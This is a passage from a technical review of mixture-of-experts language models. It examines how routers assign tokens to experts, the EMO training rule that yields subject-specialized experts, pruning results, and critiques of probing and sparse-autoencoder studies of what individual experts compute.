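The pool consists of experts 1 and 2. In a standard model, "the" would go to expert 3, which might specialize in articles. Here it has to go to expert 2, which also processes other tokens from the document.

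The rule allows experts that specialize in articles such as "the", but makes them unlikely. If each token uses eight experts from a pool of 32, the average expert in the pool processes a quarter of the document's tokens. An expert that the router favours only for articles would rarely have a high enough average to enter the pool.

This rule conflicts with small-batch balancing, which spreads a document's tokens over all experts. Training was unstable when Wang, Bhagia and Min combined the two, so they balanced over many documents at once, as Qiu and colleagues had proposed. They also drew a new pool size at random for each document. In smaller trials, a model trained only with pools of 32 experts scored 36.6% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU when it ran with 32 experts and 29.6% when it ran with 8. A model trained with random pool sizes scored 37.0% and 33.7%.

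The main model has 14 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion per token. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained both this model and a standard one with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens of OLMoE's data.

### From prepositions to politics

To compare the standard model with EMO, the researchers grouped the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents into 32 clusters by their routing probabilities. A language model then described each cluster. In the standard model, the descriptions included "prepositions", "proper names", "copula verbs" (forms of "be") and "definite articles". In EMO, they included "health, medical & wellness", "news reporting" and "US politics & elections".

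The pool rule requires all tokens in a document to use the same pool of experts, but it doesn't determine which documents share a pool. An arbitrary division, with a recipe and a court judgment in the same pool, would also satisfy the rule, so the grouping by subject emerged in training.

EMO's domain specialization is also harder to explain by vocabulary than earlier domain results. Most tokens of an EMO document fell into the same cluster, and many of them must have been common words that appear in every document. The router must have treated "the" in a medical article differently from "the" in a political one. Wang, Bhagia and Min don't report the figures for individual words that would confirm this. They do report that one cluster received the first token of every document, and that by the second token the model had usually adopted a routing pattern that often lasted for the rest of the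 text.

A larger comparison used 20 million web documents that another project had sorted into 24 subjects. It averaged the use of each expert within each subject, then measured how similar the averages were between subjects, where 1 means identical proportions. Most pairs of subjects scored above 0.6 in the standard model. In EMO, scores were mostly below 0.4, especially in later layers, and related subjects were more similar than unrelated ones.

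### Keeping only some of the experts

If a model's experts specialize by subject, the model should be able to answer questions on one subject without most of its experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min ranked the experts by average routing probability on sample questions from a subject, kept the top ones in each layer and deleted the others. They did this separately for 16 subject areas of MMLU and for similar areas in a harder version of the exam.

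EMO lost about 1 percentage point with a quarter of its experts and about 3 with an eighth, while the standard model lost about 10 and 15. A more elaborate method of choosing experts didn't prevent the standard model's large losses, whereas a single prompt with worked examples was enough to find a good subset for EMO. With eight experts per layer, the standard model answered a question about hours of sleep by repeating "2005". EMO with eight experts answered it correctly but got an equally simple question about car washes wrong.

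Wang, Bhagia and Min also introduced the pool rule late, in the last 50 billion tokens of training, in a model that had trained normally until then. The table gives average MMLU accuracy after they removed experts:

| Experts kept per layer | Pool rule throughout | Pool rule only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8% | 42.3% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% |

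Even the version that adopted the pool rule late lost only 3.5 points when limited to a quarter of its experts. Early routing choices are evidently less permanent than the OpenMoE results suggested, although using the rule from the start worked better.

The averages leave out MMLU's "other" category, which mixes many subjects. On that category, subsets of EMO did worse than small models trained from scratch. Wang, Bhagia and Min see this as further evidence of specialization, since no small group of experts covers everything. This weakness also limits the method to tasks with a clear subject.

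### What EMO costs

Wang, Bhagia and Min write that the full EMO model matches the standard one. Their figures show a small loss on four of five sets of tests:

| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, the harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Each difference could be chance, because they trained only one model of each kind at this length. But in a pair of models trained on 130 billion tokens, EMO was behind on the same four and ahead on MMLU again. The rule probably lowers scores by one or two points on some tasks. Whether this loss would grow or shrink in much larger models is unknown.

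ModuleFormer, an earlier model from 2023 with the same goal, rewarded the router for making tokens and experts informative about each other, much as LIMoE's entropy losses did. When Wang, Bhagia and Min tried to reproduce it, their version did no better than a standard model and broke down when run with fewer than 40% of its experts. A router can score well on this reward by grouping prepositions together, whereas the pool rule favours grouping tokens by subject matter.

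### Is shallow specialization necessary?

In the middle and later layers, EMO grouped tokens by subject, while its standard counterpart grouped them by word class, even though both had the same data, the same number of experts and the same kind of linear router. A linear router can therefore identify the subject of a text from the hidden states, at least when the router and the hidden states develop together. This is consistent with the geometric explanation, which allows either grouping.

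Balancing load over small batches only partly explains why experts specialize in shallow patterns. *EMO* lists this practice among OLMoE's outdated features, yet one of OLMoE's first-layer experts received nearly every token of arXiv papers. EMO's standard counterpart seems to have balanced over many documents and still produced clusters of prepositions and articles. Wang, Bhagia and Min note that Qwen3 also balanced this way, and Bandarkar and colleagues found very few mathematics specialists in its middle layers. Balancing over varied text removes an obstacle to domain experts but does not itself cause them to form.

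The more basic cause is probably that the router picks experts for each token independently. Word class is easy to determine from a single hidden state, word classes occur in similar proportions in every text, and nothing in standard training rewards sending a document's tokens to the same experts. This design choice is sensible if the only goal is to predict text well, since the standard model still scored slightly higher on most tests.

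The early layers may be different. Even in EMO, they showed little grouping by subject, although the pool rule applied to them too. The reason for the weak grouping is probably that the hidden state in those layers is still close to the bare token.

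## What experts compute, beyond the words they receive

Most of the evidence so far comes from lists of the tokens that routers send to experts, and such lists can be a poor guide to what the experts do. In one case that Herbst and colleagues describe, expert 59 in layer 14 of OLMoE mostly receives connecting words such as "and", "of" and "into". A token list would group it with the conjunction experts of ST-MoE, but the vector it adds to the hidden state makes words such as "raid", "spell" and "class" more likely. The connecting words come from texts about role-playing games, and the expert helps the model continue these texts with the right jargon. After "go into", for example, it makes "dungeon" more likely.

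The list misleads because a handful of function words make up much of any text, and counting by word merges all the contexts in which each one occurs. *SAE Interprets MoE* gives another example, expert 72 in layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most of its routing weight comes from "the", "and", "of" and other function words. Dropping the five most common words and favouring distinctive ones makes the list more informative, but it still omits half of what the expert does. The expert contributes to patterns in the layer's output that concern exercise and health, and to others that concern algorithms. One of the algorithm patterns is active only at the "<=" sign in a binary search, a way of finding an item in a sorted list, and a token list could show only the "<=", without the binary search around it.

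### The same word with different meanings

One way to look beyond lists of tokens is to keep a word the same and change its meaning. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) did this in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* with 1,000 sentence pairs from the WiC (Words in Context) dataset. The sentences in each pair share a target word, used either in the same sense, as when two people carry camping gear, or in different senses, as when a person carries gear and sound carries over water.

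Each sentence came with a request to define the target word. The researchers also supplied the start of the model's reply, ending with the target word, apparently so that they could record its routing there. The words just before it were therefore the same for both sentences, so any information about its sense had to arrive through attention. Both kinds of pair contain two different sentences, so a change of surroundings alone can't explain a difference between the two kinds.

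To compare models with different numbers of experts, Olson and colleagues corrected the overlap for chance:

$$\text{score}=\frac{o-k^2/N}{k-k^2/N}$$

Here *o* is the number of experts the two occurrences share, *k* is the number each uses, and *N* is the number in the layer. DeepSeek-R1 chooses 8 of 256 experts, so chance would give an average overlap of 8²/256, or 0.25 experts. If two occurrences share six experts, the score is 5.75/7.75, or about 0.74.

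In all six models tested, from the DeepSeek, Mixtral and Llama 4 families, two occurrences of a word shared more experts when the word had the same sense in both than when the senses differed. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001) and was largest in the middle layers. It tended to grow with model size, although Llama 4 Scout was an exception and the models also differ in many other ways.

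But the effect is small. The chart of average differences only goes up to about 0.06, which in DeepSeek-R1 would be less than half an expert out of eight. Olson and colleagues show that routing isn't only token-based. They also write that their findings challenge the assumption that it is primarily token-based, but an effect this small could occur even if the token mattered far more than its sense. Some of the effect may also be grammatical, because "carry" has an object in the sentences about gear and none in the one about sound.

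In a second test, Olson and colleagues replaced "glorious" in "My last show was glorious!" with either "splendid", which means the same here, or "notable", which doesn't. In all six models, words with equivalent meanings shared more experts than words with different meanings. This is weaker evidence, since "glorious" and "splendid" probably have similar vectors in any sentence, so a router that ignored context could produce the same result.

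They also studied DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in a game about tuning a reactor. Three experts often ran at words such as "Wait" and "hypothesis", but their token lists all started with "reactor", presumably because the text was about one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which splits a hidden state into features, was more helpful. One of its features grouped "Wait" with "bet", "probably" and "attempt", and these words shared many experts. Olson and colleagues conclude that experts also specialize by thought process. But they don't report how often the same experts run across all tokens, and two of those experts, 136 and 138, also appear in the results for a feature that covers "UUID" and "formatted".

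### How many neurons a concept needs

Herbst and colleagues asked whether an expert's neurons are less polysemantic than those of a dense model, which has one feed-forward network per layer and no router. They used *k*-sparse probing, which measures how well a few neurons predict whether a token has some property, such as being part of a superscript.

The method first compares each neuron's average activation on tokens with the property and on tokens without it. If a neuron averages 3.0 on superscripts and 0.2 elsewhere, the difference is 2.8. The *k* neurons with the largest differences become the inputs to a simple classifier, called a probe, which is trained on three quarters of the tokens and tested on the rest. If a single neuron is enough, the network has something close to a dedicated neuron for that property, whereas if the probe needs dozens, the information is spread across them.

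Herbst and colleagues probed six MoE models and six dense ones for 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX (a markup language for scientific documents), 20 code elements and 10 properties of a token's characters, such as containing a digit. For each concept, they probed every layer of the dense models and every expert in every layer of the MoE models, then reported the best result. Probes that used one neuron from the best expert often had near-perfect F1 scores. One-neuron probes of dense models scored much lower, but the dense models partly caught up as *k*, the number of neurons, increased. Among the MoE models, those that use a smaller fraction of their experts per token scored higher, and Mixtral scored lowest.

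Most of these concepts are surface properties, so the results say little about whether experts also have dedicated neurons for subjects such as medicine.

### Why the comparison favours MoE models

Reporting the best result gives MoE models many more attempts:

| Model | Type | Networks probed per concept | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | dense | 32 | 0.35 million |
| Qwen3-4B | dense | 36 | 0.35 million |
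| Mixtral 8x7B | MoE | 256 | 3.7 million |
| OLMoE | MoE | 1,024 | 1.0 million |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE | 6,144 | 4.7 million |

The experts also had fewer test tokens than the dense layers, because Herbst and colleagues kept only the tokens that the router sent to each expert. They started with 5,000 tokens per concept. If the router spread the load evenly, a Qwen3 expert would receive about 312 tokens, 78 of them for testing, while a layer of a dense model would have 1,250 for testing. Suppose that every probe in both models were really 90% accurate. An expert's probe would have a 0.9<sup>78</sup>, or about 0.027%, chance of getting all 78 right, so one or two of the 6,144 experts would be expected to get a perfect score by luck. The best of the 36 dense layers would score about 92%. Herbst and colleagues mention only a training set and a test set, so they presumably also used the test set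 to choose the best expert.

The filter creates a second problem, because the tokens that reach one expert may not be half positive and half negative, as the full set of 5,000 was. If 95% of the tokens in an expert's sample contain digits, a probe that labels every token positive has an F1 score of 0.97 without using any neuron. Choosing the best expert for each concept would tend to select such cases. Shallow specialization by the router could therefore look like dedicated neurons inside the expert. This would also explain why using one neuron worked as well as using 64.

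Herbst and colleagues controlled for model size but not for the number of attempts. They matched MoE and dense models by active parameters, and they also compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B, a dense model with about the same total number of parameters. OLMoE did better even though OLMo-7B uses seven times as many parameters per token, which is a good answer to the objection that MoE models are simply bigger. But OLMoE had 1,024 attempts and OLMo-7B had 32. The trend among MoE models has the same weakness, since Mixtral also has the fewest experts to try.

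They acknowledge the filter and describe the router as having already done a first, coarse sorting. Their conclusion may well be right, but a stricter test would choose the best expert on one set of tokens and score it on another, with equal numbers of positives and negatives in each set. It would also choose from as many groups of neurons in the dense model as there are experts in the sparse one.

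### One sentence for each expert

Herbst and colleagues then treated each expert as a unit and had a language model describe it. They ran two million tokens of text through the models in 32-token snippets and, for each expert, ranked the snippets by the largest vector that the expert added to the hidden state. They gave the language model 20 of the top 40 snippets and the words that the expert promoted most, and asked it to state the expert's role in one sentence of 3 to 12 words. They then gave a second model that sentence, ten more of the top snippets and ten snippets from other experts, and asked it to tell the two kinds of snippet apart.

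They did this for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5, roughly 1,100 experts in total. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8, compared with 0.67 for answering "yes" to everything. The roles range from completing chemical suffixes such as "-amine" to continuing patent documents. One expert in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

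Some descriptions were wrong because they reflected incidental features of the snippets. One OLMoE expert's description was "Mid-word and terminal suffixes within proper nouns, brands, and technical terms", but the expert responds to whatever follows beginnings such as "up", "off" and "we", which happened to occur in "upholstered", "Offenbach" and "WeWork". A Qwen3 expert's description mentioned philosophical and legal propositions because a few snippets cited Socrates and Murphy's Law, but the expert responds to explanations of any kind.

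To check that the descriptions capture what experts do, the researchers wrote 20 test prompts for each of 30 OLMoE experts, using only the expert's description. Each prompt has a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room". They multiplied each expert's output by the target's vector in the matrix that produces the next-word scores, then ranked the experts in the layer by the result. In most cases the expert being tested ranked first or elsewhere in the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the router did not select it 80% of the time.

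The experiment shows that the descriptions predict fairly well when an expert will run, and that some experts are the largest contributors to the word they should promote. But the figures are less impressive than they sound. Only eight experts run on each token and the others contribute nothing, so any selected expert that promotes the target at all is among the top eight contributors. An OLMoE expert picked at random would go unselected 87.5% of the time, so going unselected 80% of the time is not unusual.

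Herbst and colleagues call this causal evidence, but they didn't remove any experts. They calculated only how much an expert directly promotes a word, not how it affects later layers or whether other experts would compensate if it were removed. Engmann and colleagues did little damage when they switched off experts in OLMoE's early layers, which is a reason to be cautious about the causal claim.

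### Narrow outputs from ordinary inputs

Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform narrow tasks and are neither domain specialists nor token processors. Their main example, expert 17 in OLMoE's last layer, closes brackets in LaTeX formulas.

They support this with a measure of how unusual an expert is within its layer. They sorted the vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens, from 10 broad ones to 5,000 narrow ones, and compared the expert's distribution over the clusters with the layer's average. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the tokens an expert receives and for those it promotes:

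| OLMoE expert | Receives, 10 clusters | Receives, 5,000 clusters | Promotes, 10 clusters | Promotes, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Fragments of Asian and African names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The first two experts receive nearly the same mix of tokens as the rest of their layer but promote a very unusual mix. This is the best evidence that a list of the tokens an expert receives can fail to show what the expert does. The third expert receives a distinctive set of tokens, but its output is fairly ordinary.

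The measure gives weaker support to the claim about narrow tasks. Herbst and colleagues infer that the experts are narrow from the late-layer scores, which are far higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. But merging clusters can only hide differences. If brackets and commas are in one cluster, an expert that promotes only brackets looks the same as one that promotes only commas. Scores therefore tend to rise with the number of clusters for any specialized expert, even one with a broad subject. A high score also doesn't show whether an expert has one narrow task or five unrelated ones, because either would give an unusual distribution.

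### Experts that need an "or"

Lasy and colleagues argue that most experts have several unrelated specialities, which they call superposed specialization. Every expert must handle many topics and constructions, and unrelated ones may share an expert more easily. Bruises and diodes rarely come up in the same passage, so one expert can learn to process both with little risk of confusion. Two kinds of injury would interfere with each other more. This fits the hash-layer experiments of Roller and colleagues, where spreading similar tokens over different experts gave better predictions than grouping them. Load balancing within small batches, which discourages experts from specializing by subject, may also contribute.

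To test the idea, for each expert they took the 20 SAE features that best predicted its selection. They had a language model describe each feature, then sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. They reasoned that if an expert had one coherent domain, its 20 features should share a cluster. Each expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 expected for features drawn at random.

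So experts are about a third less scattered than random collections, though far from uniform. But expecting all of an expert's features to fall in a single cluster is very strict. With 50 clusters for everything in language, an expert that does specialize in medicine might have features in separate clusters for anatomy, drugs and hospital records. A better benchmark would be the number of clusters that a known subject occupies.

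RouterInterp, their method for describing experts, starts from the same kind of features. For each feature, it estimates how much removing it would reduce the margin by which the expert's score exceeds the score needed for selection. It keeps the 45 most important features and, for each, collects passages where the feature is active, one set where the expert runs and another where it doesn't. A language model turns this information into one description of the expert. Another model then uses the description to judge whether the expert ran on the highlighted tokens in each of 100 new passages. The expert ran on those tokens in 15 of the passages.

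| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up in the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Written description of frequent tokens | 0.35 | not given |
| Written description of frequent token pairs | 0.42 | not given |
| Written description of passages with high router scores | 0.42 | not given |
| Method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

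These are F1 scores, and answering "yes" every time would give 0.26. In gpt-oss-20b, a list of an expert's frequent tokens is therefore only slightly better than no information about the expert. Lasy and colleagues report that written descriptions improve on the look-up by about 65%, but the look-up is a bare list. The improvement over the best written descriptions that don't use features is about 18%.

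Even the best descriptions leave much unexplained. On gpt-oss-20b, a typical one matches about 10 of the 15 passages it should and wrongly matches about 11 of the other 85. The judging seems sound, since two people who labelled 150 of the examples agreed with the judging model at least as often as with each other.

The descriptions often join unrelated things with "or". One gpt-oss-20b expert responds to words for injuries such as "bruised", to code and scientific notation, to the endings of brand names, and to electronic components such as diodes. Another responds to instructions for C compilers and to herbs and spices.

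The method makes such lists more likely, because the language model receives 45 groups of passages and is told to keep distinct patterns separate, and because longer descriptions score better. But the model is also told to merge similar groups, and it may describe an expert with a single pattern if it finds only one.

### Dividing a feature among experts

The features in RouterInterp describe the hidden state before the layer's work. *SAE Interprets MoE* instead trains an SAE on the layer's output, which makes it possible to calculate how much each expert contributes to a feature. The output is a weighted sum of what the experts produce, and an SAE detects a feature by taking a dot product with that sum. The activation of feature *i* is therefore itself a sum over the chosen experts *T*:

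$$f_i=\sum_{j\in T} g_j\,(e_i\cdot u_j)+b_i$$

Here *g<sub>j</sub>* is the router's weight for expert *j*, *u<sub>j</sub>* is that expert's output, *e<sub>i</sub>* is the vector that detects the feature, and *b<sub>i</sub>* is a constant. If experts A and B have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and their outputs have dot products of 5 and 1 with the feature's vector, then A contributes 3 and B contributes 0.4, so A accounts for 88% of their total. This split is exact because no non-linear step comes between the experts' outputs and the sum. The later steps are less exact because the method drops negative contributions before averaging the shares over a large body of text.

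An expert "dominates" a feature if its average share is at least 20% after the shares of all 128 experts are rescaled to sum to one. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 62% of about a million features have exactly one dominant expert, and another 23% have two. Most pairs of experts have almost no dominated features in common. This doesn't mean that each expert has one job, because many of the features are so narrow that they occur only in nearly identical contexts, where the router would choose the same experts anyway. An expert also dominates about 9,000 features on average, and these may be unrelated to one another.

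To find out what they are about, the study had a language model describe up to 2,000 of each expert's features and condense them into a label. It then checked four experts in more detail, by asking what share of their features belonged to a theme:

| Expert in layer 30 | Theme | Share of its features | Share among other experts' features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
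| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

Expert 57 dominates features for the code that controls how a web page looks and reacts, such as layout rules and responses to mouse clicks. Its specialty is much narrower than code in general but broader than a single operation. Counting how often each expert runs on code wouldn't distinguish Expert 57 from the Java expert.

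Some experts still specialize in surface categories. When a language model sorted the 128 labels into groups, the largest was computing, with 28 experts, followed by "text form", with 21 experts for punctuation, line breaks, garbled characters and the like. The groups for text form, language, and names and identifiers together contained 36 experts, or 28%, that had no subject in the usual sense. Some experts in the computing group also specialize in form, such as one for code indentation.

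These results come from one model and mostly one layer. The SAE misses about a quarter of the variation in that layer's output, and some of that may come from experts whose roles are harder to interpret. The four experts in the table are favourable examples. More than a dozen of the 128 labels combine unrelated subjects, including "programming string manipulation and recipes" and "Python competitive programming and Star Wars". The number of experts that mix subjects could be higher, because labels were limited to nine words and the language model had instructions to drop themes that didn't fit.

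### One task or a bundle?

Herbst and colleagues found one readable task per expert, while Lasy and colleagues found bundles of unrelated features, even though both studied OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b or similar models. They disagree partly because they measured different things. Herbst and colleagues looked for a single theme in the cases where an expert adds most to the hidden state. Lasy and colleagues described everything that makes the router choose the expert, however little the expert then contributes. The router could choose an expert for text about injuries, code and diodes, but the expert might make a large contribution only on the code. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that an expert's internal features may each have one clear meaning while the routing decision mixes them.

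They also tried the other group's method on their own test. It scored 0.31 on OLMoE, and 19% of the descriptions were narrow enough to score zero. They caution against comparing this directly with the original scores above 0.8, because the original test used only passages where the expert was most active, with as many positives as negatives. But the drop suggests that a one-sentence description fits the passages where an expert is most active much better than the other text it processes.

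The load on each expert supports the same conclusion. An average OLMoE expert processes one token in eight, and closing brackets in LaTeX can make up only a small part of those tokens. The table of received tokens confirms that the bracket expert gets a nearly ordinary mix. It either does very little with the other tokens or does things with them that its description leaves out. Herbst and colleagues don't claim that experts have only one role, and they say that some mixing of concepts probably remains.

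An expert that handles unrelated topics might still perform a single task. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether a router groups tokens because they are alike or because they need the same kind of processing. For example, an expert might treat both herbs and compiler instructions as items in a list. If so, describing the expert by topic would make one operation look like several.

Based on current evidence, I think the bundle better describes what reaches an expert in general, while the narrow task describes what some experts do most strongly. *SAE Interprets MoE* reports examples of both, with a Java expert whose features are 87% about Java and another expert for both algorithms and fitness. Removing single experts would test this more directly. If the bracket expert has one task, removing it should make the model worse at closing brackets and at little else.
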